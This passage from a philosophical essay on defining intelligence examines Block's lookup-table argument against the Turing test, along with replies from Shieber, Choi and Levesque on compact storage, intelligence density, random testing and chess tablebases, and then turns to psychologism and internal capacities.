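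In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) points out another problem with the phrase "explosion of search". The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but its search time need not. In the tree version, the machine follows one branch for each remark, so a conversation twice as long takes about twice as many steps. A condition on search time alone would therefore not rule out the table.

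### Compact storage

Under what Shieber calls the compact conception of intelligence, an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks "without requiring storage exponential in the length of the sequence". Block objects that a condition about exponential growth is ad hoc, since it excludes one counterexample but may not exclude others. Shieber replies that his condition isn't ad hoc, because it states precisely what people find objectionable about the table, which is its reliance on memorisation.

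Stating the requirement in terms of storage instead of time also answers much of Block's worry about people. A chess player who looks further ahead may need exponentially more time, but she can forget one line of play before starting the next. Šekrst and Skansi point out more generally that a computation can reuse space but not time. A person's brain doesn't grow exponentially during a conversation, so people can satisfy the compact conception even if some of their thinking takes exponential time.

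A single table has a fixed size, but the size of the table needed grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To judge one machine, we can compare its storage with the number of situations it handles. The tree for ten exchanges stores 88,572 replies, one for each possible sequence of remarks. A system that handled the same conversations with a thousand stored sentences and some rules for combining them would have to reuse its material.

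Shieber states the compact conception as a sufficient condition, whereas the complexity requirement is a necessary one. The difference matters for the man with an exceptional memory who memorises a whole conversation table. He can still think, and filling his memory doesn't make him unintelligent. If we turn compactness into a requirement, it should apply to the storage that a particular capability needs, not to everything in the system. The man would then get no credit for the memorised conversation but would keep the credit for his other capabilities.

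Dowe and Hajek (1997) make a similar proposal in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*. As McDermott describes it, they would require a program to pass the test and be of reasonable size, so that it achieves "compression" of information about the world. Long multiplication compresses the products of all whole numbers into a table of single-digit products and a few rules. A list of random door codes can't be compressed, so under this requirement, nobody would get credit for knowing the codes, however many there were. That seems right, because learning them takes only memory.

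In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) suggests testing AI by how much a program can compress a standard collection of text, rather than by conversation. Text is easier to compress if you can predict what comes next, and predicting it well takes knowledge of language and the world. But a program that already contained the whole collection could "compress" it to a single instruction to print it. To exclude this trick, the examiner must count the size of the program as well as that of the compressed text, and so again has to look at more than results.

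Šekrst and Skansi report an argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that compactness matters. A giant table that passed the Turing test would seem irrelevant to intelligence, since its size would explain its success. If a compact and efficient program passed, we would need another explanation, and the natural one would be that it could learn, reason and represent things abstractly. This makes compactness good evidence for those abilities, though the argument relies on the program being efficient as well as small.

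### Choi's intelligence density

Choi turns the comparison between size and achievement into a number, which he calls intelligence density:

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

Here *S* is the system, *C*(*S*) is its description length and *N*(*S*) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. The logarithm is to base 2, so it is the number of times you would have to double 1 to reach *N*(*S*). It is about 6.6 for 100 outputs and about 13.3 for 10,000.

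Two outputs are independent if neither helps to give a shorter description of the other. Requiring independence prevents a system from earning a high score by producing the same thing in slightly different forms. Water flows downhill in almost exactly the same way on a slope of 30 degrees as on a slope of 31, so a river has about one independent output. A pseudo-random number generator, which uses a fixed rule to produce numbers that look random, also scores close to zero, because each number determines the next.

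Choi's multiplication examples and his small conversation table give the following results:

| System | Description length in bits | Log of the number of outputs | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom square, 10 × 10 | 700 | 6.6 | 0.0095 |
| Table of products, 100 × 100 | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.00019 |
| Long multiplication, two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Long multiplication, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |
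| Conversation table, 100 words | About 10⁴⁰³ | About 1,300 | About 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

The classroom square stores 100 products at 7 bits each, so its density is 6.6 divided by 700, or a little under 0.01. Only 42 different products appear in the square, because some, such as 56 (7 × 8 and 8 × 7), occur more than once. Counting only these would reduce the density to about 0.008, which doesn't affect the argument.

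For the table with 100 rows and 100 columns, Choi gives a density of 0.00005, but his formula gives 13.3 divided by a description length of 70,000 bits, or 0.00019, which is nearly four times as much. He also allows only 7 bits for each product, although products up to 10,000 need 14. Correcting this would double the description length and reduce the density to 0.000095, still almost twice his figure.

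The errors don't affect the contrast with long multiplication. Choi estimates that the school method needs the 700 bits of the classroom square and about 100 more for the rules about carrying and splitting numbers into digits. For two-digit numbers, it produces the same 10,000 answers as the larger table from a description about 1/88 as long, so its density is about 88 times as high. The method needs no more rules for longer numbers, but each extra digit in both numbers adds 6.6 to the logarithm, so its density rises without limit.

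The conversation table is at the other extreme. It has 10⁴⁰⁰ replies, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 1,300, roughly the number of bits in each reply. These two figures cancel, leaving a density of about 1 divided by the number of replies. A table for an hour's conversation would have an even lower density.

In general, doubling the number of entries in a table doubles its description length but adds only 1 to the logarithm, so the density falls towards zero as the table grows. Choi's summary of his examples mistakenly shows the logarithm growing in proportion to the number of entries, which would keep the density constant.

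These results depend on measuring the system as it is built. A short program could generate the whole 100-by-100 table by running long multiplication 10,000 times, so the shortest description of the table is not much longer than 800 bits. If *C* were the length of that description, the table and the school method would have almost the same density. Choi instead counts what the system has stored before it starts to answer, which for a table means every entry.

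### What the density leaves out

A minimum density can't serve as the complexity requirement, because simple devices can have a very high density. Choi assigns a density of 0.25 to a single logic gate, which combines two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. A brain with 10¹⁴ bits that could produce as many replies as the small conversation table would have a density of about 0.00000000001. That is vastly higher than the table's density, but the classroom square's is some 700 million times higher still. If the minimum were low enough for the brain to meet, the square and the gate would meet it too.

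Choi recognises that general-purpose systems have a low density because they cover so many subjects, and he doesn't set a minimum density. In his test, a system "knows" a subject if it can produce ever more independent outputs as the subject expands, while its description stays the same length. Long multiplication passes because the same rules work for numbers of any length, but a lookup table fails because it needs new entries for longer numbers. The test requires generalisation from a fixed description, so it excludes the classroom square and the logic gate however dense they are.

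It also excludes two machines that Block describes in reply to people who want a Turing test without a time limit. In one, programmers who never see the judge's remarks keep adding conversations to the tape during the test. This machine can continue indefinitely, but only because its description keeps growing. The other stores conversations that loop back to their beginnings after perhaps a thousand years. It can also continue indefinitely, and its description is fixed, but it has a limited number of different outputs.

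The condition doesn't require the outputs to be correct. Choi describes a system that produces endless wrong answers as a poorly calibrated generaliser, not an unintelligent one. A program that used long multiplication and then added 1 to every result would do as well by his measure as long multiplication itself. He also accepts that a source of truly random numbers technically passes. The condition would be hard to believe as a complete definition of intelligence, but these cases are less of a problem for a complexity requirement, because the definition also requires the capability to perform tasks. The program that adds 1 can't multiply, and the random source can't perform any task that has right and wrong answers.

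### Unlimited questions

Choi offers a proof that a table couldn't pass as a speaker of Chinese. He uses the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Someone could ask the man to multiply any two whole numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. A table of all the answers would need infinitely many entries, but a book has finitely many pages. So the part of the book that deals with arithmetic must contain a procedure.

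Choi's proof is valid if questions can be any length, but a timed conversation limits their length. A judge who types ten characters a second for an hour can type 36,000 characters, so the numbers in any question must have fewer than 36,000 digits altogether. There are finitely many such questions, so a large enough table could answer all of them. The definition already excludes tables with gaps, because they lack the capability, and the proof doesn't apply to a table without gaps.

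Choi concedes that the conversation table example still seems to work when the task has a limit, but gives two further reasons to reject it. The first is that the table would fail on questions that combine subjects in a way its makers hadn't stored. But a complete table covers every possible conversation, including those that combine arithmetic with geography. The second is that the table would be too large to fit in the universe, which doesn't affect an argument about what is conceivable.

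A task with no time limit would exclude any finite lookup table, but people would fail it too. Block observes that few people could keep up a Turing test for ninety years and that nobody could for five hundred. An idealised person with unlimited time and memory might go on forever, whereas a complete table for a one-hour conversation stops after an hour. But to describe this person, we have to say which parts of the mind get extra capacity and which stay the same. Block warns that memory might be so closely tied to the way people process language that it makes no sense to extend one without changing the other.

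For arithmetic, it is easy to separate the fixed system from its growing memory. Choi imagines a man who can only add single digits and carry, but who has a scratchpad. He multiplies 3 by 4 by adding 3 to a running total four times, keeping count as he goes. For larger numbers, he follows the same rules and uses more paper. Conversation is different, because a woman who talked for a century would learn new facts and change her mind. Someone would have to decide whether she was a fixed system with a growing notebook or a system whose description was growing.

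### The adding circuit

Under Choi's condition, an electronic circuit that adds two binary numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need more logic gates. Doubling the number of digits doubles both the description length and the logarithm of the number of outputs, so the density stays the same. This is surprising because the circuit is far smaller than a lookup table. A standard design uses five gates for each digit, so a circuit for numbers of 32 binary digits needs 160, while a table would need an entry for each of the about 18 billion billion pairs of numbers that the circuit adds correctly.

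Suppose an engineer builds only one of the five-gate units and feeds it the digits in order, passing the carry from each step to the next. This device can add numbers of any length with the same few gates, so it does count as knowing addition under Choi's test. Yet both devices apply the same rule to each pair of digits, the first by using 32 copies of the unit once each for every sum and the second by using a single copy 32 times.

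Choi regards this verdict as a new prediction of his theory. It matches computer scientists' distinction between one program that works for inputs of every size and a series of circuits, each built for a particular size. The distinction is real, but it probably shouldn't decide the verdict here. A clerk could also use the 32-digit circuit to add 64-digit numbers, by adding the right-hand halves and then the left-hand halves with the carry. Choi lets the man with the scratchpad keep his count and running total on paper, outside the man's description. If the clerk may help the circuit in the same way, the circuit passes the test too.

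The compact conception avoids this difficulty because it allows storage to grow, as long as the growth isn't exponential. It groups the circuit with long multiplication rather than with lookup tables. This is surely the better classification, because a system that can do all those sums with 160 gates is not relying on memorised answers.

### Short but crude programs

A compact program can still use an unintelligent method. Consider a program that looks for proofs of mathematical conjectures by writing out every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and checking whether each one is a proof. The program is short because checking a proof takes only a few mechanical rules. The same program works on conjectures of any length, and given enough time it will find a proof of any conjecture that can be proved from its rules. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of length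 20, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 300 million billion years.

This program satisfies the compact conception and, by Choi's test, knows its subject. He says a bare program that repeats a few rules gets the most out of each bit of its description, though it may be slow. Storing useful intermediate results makes a system faster but lengthens its description and lowers its density. A mathematician who had learnt a thousand helpful theorems would therefore have a lower density than the program that tries every string.

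We could say that the proof program isn't trivial, since it works out its answers, and accept that it has a crude sort of intelligence. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can add a time limit. The conversation table answers quickly but needs exponential storage, while the proof program needs little storage but exponential time. Limiting the growth of both time and storage would exclude the table and the program but admit long multiplication. It would also bring back Block's worry that people sometimes need exponential time, unless the limit applied only to tasks of the length that people manage.

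### The particle simulator

Block's next counterexample needs neither exponential storage nor exponential time. He imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every elementary particle in your body. When light from a screen would reach your eyes, the computer works out how all the particles would move, including those in your typing fingers, and makes a robot copy the finger movements. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a ten-hour conversation takes about ten times as much work as a one-hour conversation and needs no extra equipment. If a human brain meets Choi's condition, an exact simulation of one should meet it too.

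Block thinks this machine is arguably not intelligent. When you do philosophy, it mimics you by calculating the paths of particles, which he regards as a different activity from doing philosophy. He suggests the same about machines that simulate your neurons or work from a theory of your psychology. If he is right, even a system that works out every reply efficiently may have no intelligence. He also doubts that all the unintelligent machines that could pass the test share any interesting kind of processing.

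Block's case against the simulators is much weaker than his case against the table, as he more or less admits when he says he has no space to argue for it properly. No one composed the simulator's replies in advance, and a fact you learnt years ago can influence its answers to many questions, through the simulated brain, as it would influence yours. It isn't obvious that a detailed simulation of a brain would fail Block's test, which compares the causal relations among a system's states with those among ours.

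The simulator is not trivial, since it has at least as much going on inside it as a person does. If it lacks intelligence, raising the minimum complexity won't exclude it. A complexity requirement only has to exclude systems that have too little of the relevant complexity. Compactness identifies what the conversation table lacks better than the amount of work does, because a cipher or a delay can add work to the table but can't make it compact.

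In the grid below, the minimum amount of work is just more than a single lookup. "No explosion" means that neither time nor storage grows exponentially as the task gets longer.

| Case | Enough work per answer | No explosion | Compact storage | Generalises from a fixed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom square | No | No | No | No |
| Conversation table (tree version) | No | No | No | No |
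| Conversation table in cipher | Yes | No | No | No |
| Long multiplication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding circuit, 32 binary digits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that tries every proof | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Particle simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person | Usually | Unknown | Yes | Yes, given unlimited time and paper |

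## How large a complete table would be, and whether a test can expose it

A table that never fails needs an entry for every sequence of inputs it might receive. Suppose there are *P* possible inputs at each step. There are then *P* sequences of one input, *P*² sequences of two, and so on. A table that has to respond after every input for *T* steps therefore needs this many entries:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} P^{t} = P + P^{2} + \dots + P^{T} = \frac{P^{T+1} - P}{P - 1}$$

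With three possible remarks at each turn and three exchanges, the sum is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39, as in the small conversation tree. Most of the entries are for the last step. If *P* is 1,000, the last step accounts for 99.9% of them, and each additional step makes the table about 1,000 times as large.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use this sum in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, to explain why nobody builds AI as a lookup table. They estimate that a table for chess would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also consider a self-driving taxi with a single camera that produces about 27 megabytes of images a second. The number of entries in a table for an hour's driving would have roughly 240 billion digits.

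Besides the problem of space, Russell and Norvig point out that the designer would never have time to write the table and that no machine could learn all its entries from experience. Even if the table were small enough to build, the designer would still need some way of finding the right answers. They accept that the table would do what its designer wants, but they think the job of AI is to get the same behaviour from a small program. Their example is a five-line program for Newton's method, which replaced the printed tables of square roots that engineers once used.

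The size of a table also depends on what its entries represent. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that works in two squares and can tell which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It has four possible inputs, so a table covering every sequence of up to ten inputs has 1,398,100 entries. But the cleaner doesn't need to remember anything. It can suck up dirt if there is any and otherwise move to the other square, so four entries are enough. A chess table also shrinks if it lists positions instead of whole games, because the best move hardly ever depends on how the players reached the position. A conversation table can't be shortened this way, because a sensible reply to "Yes, I lied" depends on what the judge said before.

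Block estimates the number of possible strings in an hour's conversation. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He then assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's test takes perhaps 100 sentences. Raising 10¹⁵ to the 100th power gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

Block's figure counts the sentences of both parties. In the tree version, the judge's remarks determine the replies, so if the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the table needs only about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. But judges don't have to make sense, and if they can type any of Miller's 10³⁰ grammatical sentences, the tree needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries after all.

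### A table as large as the universe

Shieber, whose compact conception of intelligence rules out exponential storage, works out how long a conversation a table could cover if it filled the entire universe:

1. Estimates from physics suggest that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. To be safe, Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 664, which he rounds up to 670. There are 2⁶⁷⁰ different messages of 670 bits, which is more than 10²⁰⁰.
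3. English letters are so easy to predict from the ones before them that each adds only about one bit of information. A message of 670 bits is therefore about 670 characters long, or roughly 140 words.
4. At 200 words a minute, it takes about 42 seconds to say 140 words.

A table needs at least one bit for every message it can answer, so no table could answer everything a judge might say in those 42 seconds. The table's replies don't count toward the 140 words, because the judge's words determine them. If the judge did only half the talking, the conversation could last about twice as long.

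The result hardly changes if the physics is wrong, because the length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of the storage. Shieber (2007) also makes a cruder estimate in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, which gives a longer version of the argument. He assumes that each bit takes up the smallest volume that has any meaning in quantum theory, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. This gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, still below his rounded figure. Even a universe with room for 10¹²⁰⁰ bits could hold a table for only about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

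Most of a table the size of the universe would be too far away to use, so Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes the speed of light into account. In his new calculation, a table filling the whole universe could cover a test of about 37 seconds, but a reply stored more than 37 light-seconds away couldn't arrive before the test ended. He finds that a table small enough to avoid this problem could cover only about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds. In his blog post *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber says that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

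### From a sample to the whole range

No table can cover every one-minute conversation, but a judge can hold only a few such conversations. To conclude that a machine isn't using a table, she needs a reason to think it would also have handled the conversations she didn't hold. Shieber draws such a reason from interactive proofs, which computer scientists use to check a claim by asking random questions.

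Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one network, redraws it with the dots in new places and asks Peter which one it is. If the networks differ and Peter can recognise them, he will always be right. If they have the same structure, the drawing could have come from either, so he can only guess. Someone guessing would get 20 answers right in a row about once in a million attempts. Victoria can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the test, although she never receives a proof in the ordinary sense.

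Shieber applies the same idea to capability by imagining a dartboard with a red region of unknown size. If darts land at random and 75% of them hit red, the region probably covers about 75% of the board. Our confidence depends on the number of darts. If only half the board were red, the chance of at least three out of four darts hitting red would be 31%, while the chance of at least 75 out of 100 hitting red would be about three in ten million.

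In the Turing test, the board is the set of all possible conversations, and the red region is the set that the machine would handle sensibly. Let *l* be the share of conversations a machine must be able to handle to count as having the capability, *s* the pass mark and *k* the number of tests. For a machine that lacks the capability, Shieber gives this limit on the chance of passing:

$$\Pr(\text{false pass}) < e^{-k\,(s-l)^{2}/(2(1-l))}$$

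Shieber sets *l* at 50% and *s* at 75%, so the right-hand side becomes *e* to the power of −*k*/16. This is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300 tests, Shieber reports 1 in 10 billion, but his formula gives *e* to the power of −18.75, or about 7 in a billion, which is about 70 times larger.

The difference matters for his claim that we could test as many machines as there are people on Earth and expect no false passes. With eight billion machines, the formula would allow almost 60 false passes. His conclusion is still correct, because the formula gives only a loose upper limit, and a sharper standard formula puts the chance of a false pass in 300 tests below 1 in 10¹⁷.

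Deciding which conversations to sample from is harder. Shieber's calculation treats all possible conversations as equally likely, but most possible strings of text are gibberish, and "Sorry, I don't follow" is a sensible reply to gibberish. A program that always gave that reply would handle far more than half of all possible conversations, so it would pass the test.

The judge must therefore sample from a narrower range, such as conversations in meaningful English. Shieber probably means this range, since his figure of one bit per character describes ordinary English. But real judges don't sample evenly from it either. Many will start with a greeting or the weather, and the makers of a partial table could prepare for that. Shieber notes that judges can base new questions on earlier answers, which may expose a weak machine sooner. The argument works as long as the judge's questions are hard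 to predict, but the formula doesn't measure how unpredictable a particular judge is.

### Adding twenty numbers

Arithmetic avoids this difficulty, because numbers are easy to choose at random. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) imagines a person in a room who can't add. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person looks up each total in a book.

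Levesque describes two books that could be used to add a list of twenty numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and so on until the twentieth leads to the total. Levesque thinks that someone who uses Book A isn't adding, even if they have memorised it. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, which is too many to fit in the universe, even though the list of numbers fits on a single page.

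Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains a table of single-digit sums with instructions for using it. The reader starts with the right-hand column, adds its twenty digits to a running total one at a time, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest to the next column. The whole task takes 200 of these small additions. Levesque claims that a person who learns Book B really can add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't realise they are doing it.

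A partial version of Book A would be almost useless. Levesque estimates that present technology could store at most about 10²⁰ numbers, which would cover one list in every 10¹⁸⁰. A single correct answer to a randomly chosen list is therefore overwhelming evidence that the person isn't relying on a table of totals.

A random test gives weaker evidence about what the person is doing instead. A larger version of Book B could store the sums of all pairs of five-digit numbers, about ten billion sums, in a little over 20 gigabytes. The reader would work through two wide columns instead of ten narrow ones. This method relies much more on stored answers than the pamphlet does, but it is still a procedure, and a random test wouldn't distinguish it from the pamphlet.

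### Why a test can't settle the matter by logic

However many observations an examiner makes, some table would have produced them all. If a machine passes 300 one-minute tests, the transcripts contain at most about 60,000 words. A table of exactly those conversations would be smaller than a megabyte and would have passed the same tests. Another 300 tests would only double the size of the smallest table that fits the evidence. The evidence would also be consistent with the complete conversation table or a person.

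The small table is unbelievable because somebody would have had to know the judge's remarks in advance. Shieber accepts that no purely logical argument rules out a table, so he has to assume both that the judge's choices were unpredictable and that storage is limited.

For this reason, a transcript is stronger evidence for the judge than for anyone else. Shieber compares it to a "cooked demo", where the questioner keeps to subjects the machine can handle. An outsider reading the transcript can't tell whether this happened. A perfect score on published questions is also poor evidence against a table, because anyone could have stored the answers.

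Random questions don't rule out a hidden helper either. Shieber likens Block's chess player, who copies moves between two grandmasters, to a fraud that computer scientists have studied. The fraudster impersonates someone by passing every security question on to that person and returning the answers.

### Block's replies about size and time

Block argues that the table's impossible size doesn't matter, because a definition must also hold in imaginary cases. Someone might instead propose a psychological law linking intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly, which needn't hold in universes where minds work differently. Block answers that limits on storage belong to physics. People might think just as they do here in a universe where gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Similarly, a universe with room for the table might also contain people like us.

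Block also suggests that the table may be physically possible. If matter somewhere in the universe can be divided without end, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. If the physics is right, the tapes couldn't fit into that space, but this doesn't affect Block's point about other possible universes.

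Another objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test can last, so a fairer test might end at a random moment. But people can't go on forever either. Block adds that even if medicine abolished death from old age, accidents would still kill people, and the programmers could make a table that lasted as long as the median person. This is a fair reply if storage is unlimited. But by Shieber's calculation, a table in our universe could last only a minute or so, whereas a person can keep talking for decades.

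Block's last and more practical suggestion is that, since people don't converse perfectly, a machine might do as well as most of them by combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist.

This machine is much less useful to his argument than the complete table. Whenever a conversation leaves the stored branches, the tricks have to produce a sensible reply to something nobody prepared for. If they usually fail, the machine lacks the capability. If they succeed on any subject a judge might raise, they generalise, and the machine is no longer obviously unintelligent.

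Block and Shieber can both be right. Shieber shows that someone who meets something that converses well in this universe can safely assume it isn't a lookup table. Block's claim is about what "intelligent" means, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone will ever meet such a table.

A similar disagreement has arisen over consciousness. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a language model could, in principle, be replaced by a lookup table with the same outputs. A theory that bases consciousness on internal workings must classify the model and the table differently, although their behaviour gives the same evidence of consciousness, so Hoel considers it refuted. No evidence of this kind could ever refute a theory that relies on outputs alone, so he considers that theory trivial. He concludes that no serious theory can count such models as conscious. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently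 Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, a 2026 reply by the blogger julianrdcosta, objects that nobody could build the table. Pythia-12b, a fairly small model, takes up about 40 gigabytes, but its table would need 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, so there would never be any behaviour to observe. Hoel answered in the comments that a substitute doesn't have to be buildable. If a clearly defined machine would disprove general relativity, he wrote, physicists couldn't dismiss it for being too big. He added that the table is only the simplest in a chain of substitutes, some far easier to build. As with Block's table, the calculation shows what we could observe, but it doesn't show that an imaginary case is irrelevant to a theory.

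### Complete tables for chess endings

Complete tables already exist for small enough domains. Chess programmers have built endgame tablebases, which record the outcome with best play for every position with only a few pieces left. One widely used collection, Syzygy, covers all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except the rare ones where castling is still possible. It holds more than 400 trillion positions in about 18 terabytes. The tables for up to five pieces take about one gigabyte, and the tables for six take about 150 gigabytes, so each extra piece makes the collection more than a hundred times as large. At that rate, eight pieces would need about 2,000 terabytes.

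A computer works out the moves, so nobody has to think of them in advance as Block's programmers do. It lists every possible position, marks those that are already checkmate, and works backwards from them. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The computer repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. This solves Russell and Norvig's problem of how to fill in the entries.

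A program plays by looking up the position each legal move would lead to and choosing a move that keeps the best available result, so it never gives up a win or loses a drawn game. In some seven-piece positions, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, if we ignore the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Grandmasters can't play such endings perfectly, and many of the winning moves make no sense to them.

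We can't use Shieber's argument to expose a tablebase, because the table fits on ordinary disks and has no gaps. An examiner who sampled a million endings at random would find no mistakes and learn nothing about the method. Requiring a more complex task wouldn't exclude the tablebase either, since these endings already defeat the best human players. Requiring compactness works better, because the tablebase stores 18 terabytes of results, while a short program could find the right move in any of these positions by trying every continuation, though that might take far too long. Most people would probably call the tablebase a superb reference work and not an intelligent player. They may be right, but their reason has to be the way it finds its moves, because they can't object that such a table is impossible.

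## Whether internal analytic capacities should count

People who deny that a tablebase is an intelligent player because of how it finds its moves are judging it by more than its results. Many definitions of intelligence also cover more than results. Legg and Hutter cite a statement signed by 52 experts, which describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complicated ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Most of these are internal analytic capacities, meaning a system's abilities to reason, abstract, plan, model and learn, as distinct from the results those abilities produce.

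An obvious objection to defining intelligence by results is that it ignores internal analytic capacities. Someone who says this might mean that these capacities are evidence of what a system can do, that they are part of what intelligence is, or that they deserve a separate score.

### Evidence, ingredient or separate score

Suppose two pupils get full marks in a test on products up to 10 × 10. One has only memorised the multiplication table, while the other has also learnt long multiplication. A teacher who knows this can predict that only the second pupil will manage 34 × 27. She cares about the capability and uses the inner capacity as evidence of it.

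Inner capacities are useful evidence only if knowing about them improves predictions about untested cases beyond what the test results alone support. They matter least when an examiner can test every case. If a teacher has checked a pupil on all hundred products in the multiplication square, asking how he does it adds no evidence about whether he can give those products.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang says that "all the difference in the inside will eventually show up in the outside". If he is right, looking inside only saves the examiner time. His claim holds for the two pupils, but not for the conversation table during its hour, because the table has no gaps for the examiner to find.

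The claim that inner capacities are part of intelligence is much stronger, because it means that two systems could have the same capability across the whole range of a task and still differ in intelligence if only one of them reasons. A convincing example of such a pair would support the claim, and Block offers the conversation table and a person. Evidence against the claim would be that people reject the table only because they suspect it would fail somewhere, or that something clearly intelligent lacks the required capacities.

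A definition that includes an inner capacity must also say what that capacity is. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and Legg and Hutter complain that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. Chen makes a similar complaint about the Cambridge Dictionary's definition, which relies on "understand" and "learn well". Scientists have no settled definition of understanding, and learning well may mean different things for a person and a machine.

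The third possibility is to report inner capacities alongside results, as some schools give separate marks for attainment and effort. Psychologists who follow Raymond Cattell already do something like this. They distinguish fluid intelligence, a general, flexible ability to deal with problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has acquired. A teenager may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but less crystallized intelligence.

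Scoring results and reasoning separately is useful if the two scores vary independently and people need both. An employer who wants someone to do the same job for years might look mainly at results, while one whose work keeps changing would also want to know how well the applicant reasons. But reasoning is hard to score without looking at results again. Psychologists estimate fluid intelligence from how well people solve unfamiliar puzzles, which is a measure of results on a different kind of task.

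Only the claim that inner capacities are an ingredient of intelligence conflicts with defining intelligence by results. Someone can use inner capacities as evidence of intelligence, or report them separately, without changing what the word means. With separate reporting, the conversation lookup table would get an excellent score for conversation and close to zero for reasoning, and people could still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

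### Psychologism and the Martians

Block's psychologism is a version of the ingredient claim. It holds that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all because they process information differently. One such pair would be enough to prove psychologism.

Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who takes the opposing view. Dummett imagines a Martian or a robot that uses language just as humans do. He says we would have as much right to credit them with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning as we have with a person, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different".

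Block thinks there is some truth in this, and he uses the example of Martians to show it. They behave like us but process information differently, as if their designers had made different engineering choices. A mind that translates sentences into a logical language before drawing inferences needs simpler rules than one that works directly in English, but it has to do more computation. Neither design is stupid, so we would have no good reason to call either mind unintelligent.

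Block can hold that inner processing matters by claiming only that some kinds of it can't produce intelligent behaviour. Similarly, an examination board can ban crib sheets without telling candidates whether to use algebra or draw a diagram, and it can accept a method that no examiner has ever seen. The Martians' way of thinking is comparable to an unfamiliar method rather than to a crib sheet.

This also explains why psychologism gives only limited support to the view that inner capacities should count. Block's condition excludes the conversation table, but it does not count planning or abstraction towards intelligence. A Martian could satisfy it without doing anything we would recognise as planning.

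The weakness of a ban is that nobody knows what else should be on the list. Block doubts that all the unintelligent machines able to pass the Turing test share any interesting kind of processing, so he can't replace the list with a general rule. Someone prejudiced against Martians could try to add their way of thinking to it. The best protection is to require a reason for every entry. The table is on the list because every reply was complete before the judge asked anything. That reason doesn't apply to the Martians, who work out their inferences whether or not they translate the sentences first.

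Block also wants to use psychologism in a wider argument about minds. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is defined by its role in causing behaviour and other mental states. Their critics imagine a person whose head contains a crowd of tiny people who together imitate the organisation of a normal mind. A common reply is that if your best friend turned out to be like this, you shouldn't think him any less intelligent, because inner differences that never affect behaviour are irrelevant. If psychologism is true, that reply is inadequate. But it doesn't follow that your friend is unintelligent, since nobody has shown that a crowd of tiny people belongs on the list.

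### What a limit on the method concedes

People who define intelligence by results may try to exclude the lookup table by adding a condition. Dennett's amendment, for example, requires a system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that anyone who accepts this condition has already accepted psychologism, because the condition restricts how the responses are produced. Two systems could then give the same responses and differ in intelligence.

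He gives much the same answer to the objection that an idealised person, unlike the table, could keep talking forever. To describe such a person, the objector has to separate the mechanisms for processing language from memory, motivation and emotion. That separation relies on claims about what goes on in the mind, which a behaviourist can't use.

Whether the complexity requirement concedes as much depends on what has to be complex. If the task has to be complex, Block's argument has no force. Chess has the same number of possible positions whatever is playing it, so two systems that can do exactly the same tasks must both meet the requirement or both fail it. The definition still depends only on results, so it can't distinguish the conversation table from a person. Removing the time limit would exclude the table, but only an idealised person could then pass, so Block's second reply would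 apply.

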